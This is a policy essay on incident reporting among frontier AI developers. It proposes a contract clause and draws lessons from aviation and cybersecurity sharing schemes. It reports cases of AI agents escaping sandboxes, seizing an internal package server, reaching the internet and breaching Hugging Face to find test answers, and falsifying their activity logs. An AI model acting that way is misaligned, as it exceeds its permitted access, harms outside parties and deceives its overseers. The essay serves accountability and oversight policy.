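Safety tests complicate the rule, because developers sometimes ask a model to break out. In April 2026 a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to escape an isolated system and send a message back, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The model did so, then went beyond the request by building a route to the wider internet. If a contract exempted everything that happens during a test, the developer would not have to report that route, but if it covered every escape, the developer would have to report each time a test worked as planned. A developer could instead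 record, before each test, the outermost boundary the model may reach, and report only if the model goes past it.

Failed attempts are near misses too, but a large developer may see too many to report each one. A quarterly count would still show other developers whether attempts were becoming more common.

### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities that people often treat as one. Information sharing is a continuing exchange of knowledge in several directions that does not depend on any particular event. Incident reporting is formal notice to an authority after a defined event, usually because a law or agreement requires it. Incident response is containing the damage and recovering from it, which the affected developer's own staff normally lead.

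A contractual duty between rivals combines elements of the first two. As in incident reporting, a defined event triggers the duty and a deadline applies, but the information goes to other developers so they can learn from it.

The Forum would leave near misses and early warning signs to voluntary sharing. It argues that if the triggers for mandatory reporting are too broad, trivial reports will obscure serious ones, and that companies will share less with one another if sharing can create a legal duty to report. It also warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports when developers are expected to have already found the cause.

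Careful drafting can meet the objections about volume and haste. Developers can report failed attempts in a quarterly count instead of through the urgent channel, and they can send a brief first notice within days and explain the cause later. Resolving the remaining objection, about legal duties, depends on regulators as well as on the contract. But under voluntary sharing, as the repeated game showed, a firm may report minor faults for years and still hide its first serious one. The Forum's members would have to make the reports themselves, so they have an interest in keeping near-miss reporting voluntary.

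### What the Forum's members share

The Forum's six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. As the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* records, they all signed an agreement in March 2025 that covers three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and poisoned training data;
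- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or to manipulate them;
- capabilities of concern, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattack skills and the ability to act autonomously.

The voluntary agreement allows members to share information and protects them when they do, but does not require them to share. Its strictest terms limit recipients to using that information for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards, designing evaluations or preparing for incidents. This resembles the rule in the Eli Lilly case, where the court punished the misuse of shared information but did not interfere with the rest of the collaboration.

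The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 progress update, reports that members have exchanged information including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum has also used the information-sharing agreement to prepare guidance and test data on biology and cybersecurity prompts that could have both legitimate and dangerous uses. It plans to bring in other frontier developers. That would fill a gap, since the Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, found no public evidence that xAI systematically shares incident data with other companies.

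The Forum's accounts of the first year do not include the number of reports members sent or any example of a member reporting a failure of its own containment. The exchanges are confidential, so such reports may exist without being public.

Forum members have obvious reasons to cooperate on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director told a congressional subcommittee that hostile distillation copies a model's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each raised the problem publicly in February. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

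Distillation also takes business from the company whose model is copied. A developer that warns its rivals about a distiller admits no fault, reveals little about its own methods and helps stop an outsider who undercuts them all. The same is largely true of warnings about jailbreaks and hackers. When a developer's own model escapes, by contrast, the developer is at fault and its rivals can use the report to win customers. The public record fits the view that firms share most readily where their commercial interests already align, though this is hard to test because the exchanges are secret. If that view is right, a binding duty would do little to increase sharing about jailbreaks or distillation and would matter most for reports of a developer's own failures.

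### The Hugging Face breach

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best test of such a duty. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show their full ability. The models ran as agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and could obtain software only through an internal package server. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, agents used this server to post messages to each other and to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to their test.

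| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew what |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in a training experiment reach the internet through the package server. | Around this time, an OpenAI team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access. |
| 26–27 June | Agents in a hacking test take administrator control of the server, and a monitoring tool raises an alert. | OpenAI responders trace the activity to the test. On-call staff advise that it need not stop. |
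| 5–6 July | The server has failed, and responders find the takeover. | OpenAI opens a security incident and tells JFrog, the software's maker, about the flaw. Its incident-response leaders do not yet see the significance of the message board. |
| 7–13 July | Hacking tests resume. Agents reach the internet through another flaw and break into Hugging Face. | Hugging Face detects an intruder. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach. | It does not know whose model was responsible. |
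| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face. | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the breach affected its data. |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests. It finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. | The two companies compare evidence and connect the events. |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its models' role. | The public learns who was responsible. |

OpenAI (2026) announced that its own security team had discovered the activity. That is true of the alert on 19 July, but Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI apparently did not know its agents had hacked an outside company until Hugging Face disclosed the breach. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face could not tell which model had carried out the attack, even after it had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

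Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI accepts part of this criticism and writes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, in hindsight.

Outsiders have checked only part of this history. OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine how the models behaved between 26 June and 13 July. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to investigate how well its safeguards or its response had worked, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The dates on which OpenAI's staff learned of each event therefore come mainly from the company's own account.

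Under a 72-hour deadline, the due date for a report would have depended on which event started the clock. The report would have been due on about 29 May if that event was the team seeing forbidden internet access, 30 June if it was the monitoring alert, 8 July if it was OpenAI opening a security incident, and 23 July if it was OpenAI connecting its agents to the breach. The first three deadlines fall before the break-in began on 11 July. The announcement on 21 July would have met only the last one.

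An earlier report might not have prevented the breach. Hugging Face is not a frontier developer and would probably not have received it. JFrog heard about one flaw on 6 July, but the agents then found another. Still, an earlier report would have allowed rival developers to check their own package servers, and somebody at OpenAI would have had to explain in writing why agents controlled an internal server. That might have alerted the company's leaders to the message board before the tests resumed.

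### What the law required

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, did not require anyone to report the breach to the state. The law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Office of Emergency Services. These include deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model outside an evaluation. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, said at a hearing in August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. It had injured nobody and had begun in an evaluation. METR found that agents falsified parts of their own activity logs, but they did so during a test.

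The threshold was partly a political compromise. A California State Assembly analysis shows that amendments to the bill limited some kinds of incident to those that result in harm, which removed near misses from those categories. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. If a developer expected California to discover one in five hidden incidents, a $1 million penalty would mean an expected loss of $200,000 for each incident it hid.

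European law is broader. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. The EU code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets a five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches. That category fits the Hugging Face case much better than anything on California's list. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities.

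It is less clear that OpenAI had to do so. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Act's duties begin when a company places a model on the market. The model that did most of the hacking was an internal prototype, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part, so the exemption for unreleased models may not cover the whole event.

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline |
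|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death, injury, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception outside an evaluation | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025 | The developer determines that a safety incident has occurred | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | A serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
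| Australia's proposal of November 2026 | Incidents at frontier developers, with details left to legislation | "Rapid" reporting |

A summary on LexBlog is the source for California's deadlines. New York's deadline is shorter, but it starts when the developer concludes that an incident has occurred, so a developer that investigates slowly gains time. The Australian plan, described in Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting*, would also require security controls throughout development, which suggests that it may cover models before release.

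The EU code is the most detailed about what follows the first report. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, reports must include a timeline, the harm, the chain of events, the model's role, the root cause and the corrective action. Developers must send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They must keep the documents for at least five years. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providing incomplete information can also lead to a fine.

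These reports go to governments, which need not pass them to rival developers and may not even reveal whether a report was late. OpenAI filed an EU report about the German wiki, where its agents had left roughly 18,000 posts over two months before outside researchers found them. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the report had arrived but would not say when OpenAI sent it. A contract could require the recipient to tell every party the date of each report, even if the contents stayed confidential.

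Under California's law, large developers must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. But a developer can assess a risk honestly and still omit events that should have changed the assessment.

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wanted the law to cover conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That wording would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not the server takeover that OpenAI discovered on 5 July, because the server belonged to OpenAI. Others could have learned from that near miss before the attack.

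OpenAI also adopted its own policy, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which appeared on 16 September and explains what the company will disclose about unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models. OpenAI published six such cases from the previous six months with it. The company also introduced a new process for raising safety issues internally, as Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. The policy goes further than the law requires, though it is voluntary.

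### GovAI's recommendations

The research organisation GovAI makes seven recommendations to policymakers for changing the law in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief that Zaheed Kara wrote in September 2026. The recommendations also provide a useful checklist for a contract.

The first two would make near-miss reporting mandatory and include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Developers could adopt both by contract, without waiting for legislation. This would go against the Forum's advice on near misses, but requiring reports only when a boundary is actually crossed would address much of its concern about trivial reports.

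GovAI's third recommendation is an independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. This would burden a developer more than a written report, because investigators need access to systems and staff. The limits on METR and Redwood's review show why the contract should set the investigation's scope in advance. After a serious failure, a developer has a strong incentive to keep its own conduct out of the inquiry.

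The fourth recommendation, more reliable attribution of agents, addresses the problem Hugging Face faced during the days when it knew it had an intruder but had no suspect. Developers could agree to check their records whenever the clearing body, the neutral organisation that receives their reports, circulated the technical traces of an unexplained attack. OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection on 20 July in much this way, by comparing credentials and an account name. With a routine check, they might have made it several days earlier.

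The fifth recommendation, that rules should specify which data developers must preserve, does the most to make the duty verifiable. The contract therefore has to name the logs developers must keep and how long they must keep them.

GovAI would also pilot safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly. Private parties can promise not to sue one another over what a report contains, but they cannot bind a regulator, a prosecutor or an injured customer. Governments have helped aviation and cybersecurity schemes protect those who report.

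The last recommendation would require developers to plan fixes for their failures, with follow-up to ensure they make them, and would spread the lessons across the industry. A contract can set deadlines for the plan and a progress report. An arbitrator can check whether a developer met those deadlines, but a braided contract would leave the quality of the repair to the parties' judgment.

### What a complainant could prove

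If the contract measures the reporting deadline from a recorded event and lists the required contents, a late or incomplete report is easy to prove from the clearing body's files and the developer's own alerts. But a developer acting honestly may leave facts out of its first report because it doesn't know them yet. A week after its announcement, OpenAI added that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services in connection with the breach, and a few more in other evaluations. A contract should therefore treat an omission as a violation only if the developer knew the missing fact or failed to send a later update.

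A failure to report is much harder to detect. GovAI observes that the public learned of recent incidents only through independent researchers, government evaluators, breached companies and the developers' own disclosures. Most of these routes work best when an incident affects someone outside the developer. Among the OpenAI incidents, the takeover of the package server in June and July had no outside victim, and OpenAI's rivals would probably never have known about it if the company had said nothing.

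Preserved records make unreported incidents easier to detect. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and its responders opened a security incident on 5 July, so an auditor with a complete register of alerts and investigations could have found both entries and asked where the reports were. Suppose a developer opens 40 security investigations in a quarter and an auditor examines ten at random. A single hidden incident has a 25% chance of being in the sample, so if the developer gains $50 million from silence, the penalty has to exceed $200 million to deter it. If the developer hides three incidents, the auditor has about a 59% chance of finding at least one. Examining every investigation that staff rated as serious would raise these chances, although staff might start to give lower ratings.

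The auditor must also be able to trust the records. OpenAI's agents falsified some of their own activity logs, so a developer could submit a false history without knowing it. The developer must store logs where the models cannot alter them, which also protects the developer by letting it prove that it concealed nothing.

Even a well-kept register will miss some events, such as something strange that an engineer notices but mentions only in conversation. Regular searches of the underlying logs can find some of these events, as Anthropic's search of its old evaluations did, but only if the searchers know roughly what to look for.

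### What a report costs and what rivals learn

A serious breach exposes a developer to legal trouble whether or not it has promised to report incidents. Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement before OpenAI came forward, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. California's attorney general later announced an investigation.

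Unlike an incident, a near miss leaves no victim to sue, and the report itself creates most of the legal risk. It gives a later victim dated proof that the developer knew about a weakness. If OpenAI had reported the forbidden internet access in May, Hugging Face's lawyers could have cited the report to argue that the July breach was foreseeable. Lawyers may overestimate how much difference a report makes, since a court can often order a company to produce its internal alerts and messages anyway. But a formal report is still easier to find and harder to explain away.

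Disclosing incidents is also embarrassing, especially when other developers stay quiet. In July, KQED noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed containment failures, and that the others' silence did not mean they had had none. Meta disclosed one soon afterwards. Until every developer reports on the same terms, those that disclose more can look more careless. Requiring all of them to report removes much of this disadvantage, and keeping the reports confidential removes some of the embarrassment.

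What rivals learn from an incident report depends on what it includes. OpenAI's public report revealed that it had an internal prototype comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents, and that another model involved belonged to the same family as its next product, Astra. Competitors would value all of this, but to protect their own systems they mainly needed to know that agents had exchanged messages through a shared package server and used it to get online.

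A clearing body can usually warn other developers without revealing secrets, but sometimes a secret is part of the explanation. If training for persistence made the agents more willing to break rules, other developers need to know about that training. The clearing body could see the details and pass on only a general warning, for example that models trained to persist at impossible tasks may attack the systems around them.

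The warnings that each developer receives from all the others probably outweigh these drawbacks for routine events, but probably not for a severe failure. The duty to share therefore needs a penalty for noncompliance.

### A specimen clause

The following clause puts these choices into contractual language. The periods and sums are illustrative.

1. A Developer shall report every event in which one of its models gained access to a network, machine, account or credential that the Developer had not authorised it to use, or disabled, evaded or falsified a monitoring or containment control. It shall also report every theft of its model weights and every event in which one of its models caused death, injury or damage above $1 million.
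2. The duty applies during training, evaluation, internal use and release, whether or not harm followed. If a test invites a model to break a control, the Developer shall report only a crossing of the outer boundary that it recorded before the test.
3. The Developer shall send a first notice to the Clearing Body within 72 hours of the earliest of the following: an employee's written record of the event, a responder's opening of an alert about it, or a message about it from an outsider. The period runs even if nobody yet understands the cause.
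4. The first notice shall state when the event happened, what kind of system it affected, which control failed, whether the event is continuing and whether outsiders are at risk. A full report on the sequence, the known causes and the planned correction shall follow within 30 days, with updates every four weeks until the Developer completes the correction.
5. The Developer may withhold customer names, model weights and release plans, but shall list the kinds of information it has withheld. It shall disclose training methods to the Clearing Body if they help to explain the event.
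6. Within two days of each notice or report, the Clearing Body shall send the other Developers what they need to look for the same weakness. It shall not pass on training methods or other commercial secrets. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security. The reporting Developer shall itself warn any outsider at risk without delay.
7. Each quarter, the Developer shall search its logs by a method that the Clearing Body has approved and report the number of failed attempts to cross a boundary. A named officer shall certify that the Developer has reported every covered event of which it knows.
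8. The Developer shall keep activity logs for twelve months in storage that its models cannot alter, and a register of alerts and investigations for five years. An auditor whom the Clearing Body appoints may inspect both.
9. A Developer that sends a required report late, omits it or knowingly falsifies it shall pay the agreed sum. It owes nothing under this clause for the event itself.

An agent's failed attempt to get online through OpenAI's package server on 8 May would have appeared only in the quarterly count. The internet access on 26 May would have required a notice within 72 hours of the first written record. The takeover in June would have required one by 30 June, because responders investigated the alert on 27 June. If the team that saw the earlier access had only talked about it, the 72-hour period would not have started in May. A developer could exploit this by discouraging staff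 from writing things down, though the agents' activity would still be in the logs that paragraph 7 requires it to search.

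## What aviation and cybersecurity show about confidential reporting

The specimen clause depends on a clearing body that rivals would trust with reports of their failures. Aviation and cybersecurity have long experience with such bodies. American pilots have reported near misses to a neutral agency since 1976, and they now send more reports than ever. Companies have exchanged warnings about hackers through private centres since the late 1990s. A federal system for exchanging these warnings opened in 2016 but lost about two thirds of its participants between 2020 and 2024.

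### A near miss that only one airline heard about

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Investigators found that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

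The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in May 1975. But pilots had a reason not to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA recognised this and asked the space agency NASA to receive the reports instead, according to the pilots' association AOPA in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. The FAA pays for it and NASA runs it.

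According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days. If the report describes a hazard that still exists, they can send an alert, without names, to whoever has the power to fix it. They may phone the reporter to clear up a detail. Then they remove everything that could identify the reporter, send back the strip of the form with the name and date stamp, and destroy the original.

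The reporter keeps the strip because it can be worth a pilot's licence. A person who broke an aviation rule escapes a fine or suspension if four things are true:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime, no accident and no lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person can prove that the report went to NASA within ten days.

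The FAA may still record a violation, and it can prove the violation with other evidence, such as radar. But a regulation reproduced in Angle of Attack's *FAR DECODED* bars the agency from using the report itself unless the report concerns an accident or a crime.

This arrangement avoids the hardest problem of proof in the duty to share incidents, which is showing that someone knew about an incident and hid it. A pilot who stays silent commits no offence, and one who wants the benefit has to prove that the report arrived on time. The weakness is that a pilot who is confident nobody noticed a mistake gains little protection by reporting it, so reporting then depends on conscience or habit.

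### What fifty years of reports achieved

ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first. It averaged 8,841 a month in 2023, and NASA says it now usually receives more than 10,000 a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. The number of reports is poor evidence of how dangerous flying is. Reports fell by 39% in 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, because the pandemic had grounded much of the fleet.

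Few reports lead to an alert. In February 2026 NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts. Many alerts concern small problems. After one, Los Angeles airport agreed to repaint and enlarge an X on a stretch of pavement that pilots could mistake for a taxiway. NASA cannot order such repairs, so it depends on the cooperation of those who can make them. Limited staff time has also restricted what NASA learns from the reports. InvestigateWest reported some years ago that NASA fully processed only 20% of them, and the system's director at the time, Linda Connell, said its funding had been flat since 1997.

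American airlines have become far safer over the same period. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint body of government and industry, calculated that the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. Reporting probably explains some of the improvement. ASRS contributed to the 1981 rule that bans unnecessary conversation and tasks in the cockpit at low altitude, and to the development of systems that warn pilots of possible collisions.

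It is not possible to say how much credit ASRS deserves for that 83% fall, which began when the system had already been running for 22 years. Every American airline gained access to it in the same month, so no comparable group went without. Other improvements also arrived alongside it. After the TWA crash, the FAA required large airliners to carry an instrument that warns the crew when the ground is close, which directly prevents that kind of accident. NASA itself calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable". The record does support the claim that reports brought hazards to light and that other people then removed some of them.

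In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board later counted 15,214 occasions in a little over three years when an airliner and a helicopter had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically around that airport. The information already existed, but nobody with authority over the routes had acted on it. A clearing body for AI could fail in the same way if its warnings went only to people who were free to ignore them.

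### Reports to the airline and data from the aircraft

Many airlines also run an Aviation Safety Action Program. Employees report mistakes to a committee of representatives from the company, the FAA and usually the union. The committee decides by consensus how to respond, and it normally chooses retraining over punishment. The FAA receives these reports directly, as it did in the mistaken 1975 arrangement, but it has signed an agreement on how it will treat them.

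Counts from these programmes are as hard to interpret as NASA's. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) covers a programme for charter operators, whose 292 members sent 1,072 reports in the first half of 2025. Monthly reports fell from 210 in January to 146 in June. ACSF, which runs the programme, suggests that winter weather, safer flying or a loss of interest in reporting could explain the fall. A clearing body that received fewer reports from AI developers would also find it hard to tell whether they were working more safely or had lost interest in reporting.

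Airlines therefore do not rely on pilots' reports alone. They also download data from their aircraft and search it for events such as an approach flown too fast, whether or not the pilots reported them. Since 2007 the FAA has sponsored a programme, run by the non-profit company MITRE, that pools these data with safety reports from many airlines. An airline can compare its rate of unstable approaches with the industry's, but cannot see the rate of any individual competitor. AI developers could similarly pool the quarterly counts of attempts by their agents to cross a boundary. The counts would come from logs, and a developer whose rate was five times the average would learn this without learning which developers had lower rates.

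### Sharing centres and coloured labels

In cybersecurity, the body that collects and passes on reports is usually an information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC. The US government began encouraging ISACs in 1998, and sectors including banking, electricity and technology now have their own. Most are private organisations. To join, a company typically has to belong to the sector, pay a fee and sign a confidentiality agreement. Members report what they have seen, such as the address of a server that attacked them, and the centre's staff pass it to the other members, leaving out the sender's name if asked.

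The sender also chooses a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, a common standard for who may see what.

| Label | Who may see the information | Possible use among AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals who receive it | The training method behind a model's escape |
| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | An unrepaired flaw in software that several developers use |
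| Amber | Those people, and clients who need it to protect themselves | The same flaw, once cloud customers are at risk |
| Green | The wider professional community, but not the public | A new way round a model's safeguards |
| Clear | Anyone | A repair that is ready to install |

The labels carry no penalty, so a centre that wants to enforce them has to write them into its membership agreement. They also restrict only who may read a message. An engineer at a rival company who properly receives a red report about a training method will remember the method, so AI developers would still need the specimen clause's limit on how recipients may use reports.

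### What the 2015 Act protects

Company lawyers worried that sharing threat information could bring lawsuits. Congress responded with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which authorises but does not require companies to exchange "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with one another and with the government. According to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), companies that share get protection from lawsuits, antitrust liability and disclosure under freedom of information requests.

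Congress gave the Act an expiry date and has since let it lapse twice, from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from 31 January to 3 February 2026. The current extension ends on 11 December 2026, according to *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026). *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to renew the protections through 2035. Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has blocked long renewals that lack a provision on free speech.

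The lapses offer a rough test of how much the protection matters. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies share intelligence about attacks. He told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). One lapse lasted six weeks and the other three days, so companies may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to restore the law.

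### The federal system that lost its members

The Act also required the Department of Homeland Security to build a channel for receiving warnings. Its cybersecurity agency, which shares the initials CISA with the Act, opened Automated Indicator Sharing in 2016. Participants' computers send and receive indicators in a standard format, in real time, for free. The department's inspector general examined the program's record in *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (DHS OIG, 2025).

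| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Participants outside the federal government fell from 252 in 2020 to 87 in 2024, and federal ones from 52 to 18. The volume of sharing did not closely follow the number of participants. It fell by less than a fifth in 2021, when half the participants left, and by 92% the next year, when a net 15 more left. The second drop happened mainly because one federal agency stopped contributing. The Record reported that the agency had unspecified security concerns about moving information into the system. When volume recovered in 2024, one private company that had joined in March supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants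 and 83% of those in the federal collection.

So most participants had contributed very little even in the good years. The inspector general blames the loss of members partly on the agency's failure to recruit and retain them. An earlier audit, DHS OIG (2022), found limited progress in improving the quality of the information, which would give a busy security team another reason to leave. The members who remain may like the service better. The auditors approached 135, but only ten answered their questions, and those ten called the service useful.

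GAO, the congressional audit office, reported in 2023 that all seven responsible federal agencies had developed the policies and procedures the law required. All the departures between 2020 and 2024 happened while the Act's legal protections were in full force. Protection from lawsuits may be necessary for some kinds of sharing, but it did not keep companies in this scheme.

### Why members take more than they give

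Suppose it costs a company $1,000 in staff time to check and send an indicator, and the warning saves each of the other 104 participants $50. The others save $5,200 in total, but the sender pays the full $1,000 and saves nothing. If it sends nothing, it still receives everyone else's warnings. Economists call this free riding, and it becomes a serious problem when most members reason the same way.

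In *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) model two firms that first choose how much to spend on security and how much security information to share, and then compete on price. They find that a firm that does more of either has reason to do more of the other. Sharing is worth more when the firms' products are closer substitutes, and larger firms gain more from it. They compare firms that each pursue their own profit with a sharing centre that chooses for the whole industry, because a firm deciding alone ignores its information's value to the other firm.

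The finding about close substitutes seems encouraging for frontier developers, whose products are often interchangeable. It differs from the result of the repeated game, in which sharing hurt a firm more when it helped a close rival, because the two models make different assumptions. Gal-Or and Ghose assume that better security attracts customers to the market as a whole, so both firms can gain. Warnings about hackers fit that assumption fairly well. The repeated game is the better guide when a report mainly helps a rival take existing customers, as a report that reveals how a developer trains its agents would.

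The Cyber Threat Alliance deals with free riding by requiring its members, many of them direct competitors, to contribute a minimum amount of threat intelligence. This is close to an enforceable process duty, and it works because security companies see attacks every day and so always have something to send. A similar minimum for reports of serious failures would not work for AI developers, because a developer may have none to report in a given quarter. The clearing body could instead require the quarterly count and the signed statement, which a developer can always produce.

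### Would the same conditions hold for frontier AI?

Experience in aviation and cybersecurity suggests that confidential reporting works best when the receiver does not punish, reporting carries little legal risk, reporters get something useful back, and one member's disaster damages all members. Aviation nearly meets all four conditions. Automated Indicator Sharing, a cybersecurity program, had legal protection and a receiver with little interest in punishing anyone, but it still shrank.

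A receiver that does not punish is the easiest of these for AI developers to arrange, because they can choose the receiver themselves. The clearing body can still fill this role under a contract that penalizes late reports, if an arbitrator imposes the penalty and the clearing body only confirms dates. Developers could adapt NASA's method to keep the clearing body out of disputes. The clearing body would give each developer a dated receipt containing a digital fingerprint of the report, then delete the report once it had sent out the warning and the developer had completed its correction. That would leave no archive of failures that could be stolen or demanded by a court. If an auditor later found an incident in the developer's own register, the developer would have to produce the receipt and a copy of the report that matched the fingerprint.

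Individuals file most of the reports NASA receives. More than half of those in February 2026 came from airline and air taxi pilots, and others came from flight attendants, mechanics and controllers. NASA stresses that they can bypass their employer as well as the regulator. The duty in the specimen clause falls on the company, which has a motive to stay silent. Developers could add a promise to let employees report directly to the clearing body and to give up any claim against them for doing so. An engineer who saw agents reach the forbidden internet in May 2026 could then have reported it without persuading a manager that it mattered. Employees would still be less protected than pilots, because perhaps five people at a developer would know about such an event and the company could guess which of them had reported it.

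Anonymity between companies is weaker still. NASA can hide one airline crew among thousands, but in a scheme with five developers, each recipient knows the report came from one of the other four. A mention of the kind of agent involved might identify the sender. The clearing body could combine several reports before passing them on, but with only a handful of serious incidents a year, it would have few to combine, and an urgent warning cannot wait. Developers should assume that rivals will work out who reported, so their protection has to come from rules about what a recipient may do with the report, including a ban on using it in advertising, lobbying or lawsuits against the sender.

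Legal protection is harder to copy. The FAA can promise pilots immunity because it is the one that would punish them, whereas developers can bind only one another. A developer that reports its own model's escape has more to fear from lawsuits than companies that share under the 2015 Act, which mostly report attacks by outsiders. The fact that sharing survived the Act's lapses therefore does not show that developers would share without protection. It is also unclear how much of a report of an escape the Act would cover. The traces that an escaped agent leaves on a victim's network look like the threat indicators that Congress had in mind, but an account of the training that led the agent to attack probably does not. Daniel thinks the existing definitions could stretch to much of what AI requires, but wants Congress to add terms for things such as distillation.

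Aviation's immunity excludes accidents, crimes and deliberate violations, and these exceptions are a sensible model for any future immunity for AI developers. Immunity with these exceptions would have protected a developer that promptly reported the takeover of its own package server, but would not have covered the later break-in at Hugging Face. This would encourage developers to report near misses, where the duty to report most needs an added incentive.

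Frontier developers would probably get more useful feedback than participants in either the aviation or the cybersecurity system. They build similar systems, use some of the same software and run similar tests, so a warning from one has a good chance of applying to the others. A member of the federal cybersecurity system, by contrast, receives millions of indicators, most of which concern attacks it will never face. The risk for AI is removing too much detail from reports. "An agent misused a shared service" protects the sender's secrets but is too vague to help anyone, while a description detailed enough to act on may reveal what the sender's agents can do. NASA's analysts are former pilots, controllers and mechanics, and a clearing body for AI would likewise need staff who understand frontier training well enough to know which details matter, but such people are scarce and most of them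 work for the developers.

AI developers' reputations are only partly tied together. A plane crash makes passengers nervous about flying, not just about one airline, and nuclear operators are so exposed to one another's accidents that they review each other's plants. An AI catastrophe would likewise damage trust in every developer and could bring severe regulation for them all. But after an ordinary failure, customers can switch to a competitor within hours, which benefits the competitor. Developers therefore have the strongest common interest in reports of the events closest to catastrophe, but these reports also reveal the most about capability.

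### Proposals for an AI sharing centre

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). According to Cybersecurity Dive, the Department of Homeland Security, the White House's cyber director and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation were responsible for setting it up. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). There was no public sign of a launch by early December.

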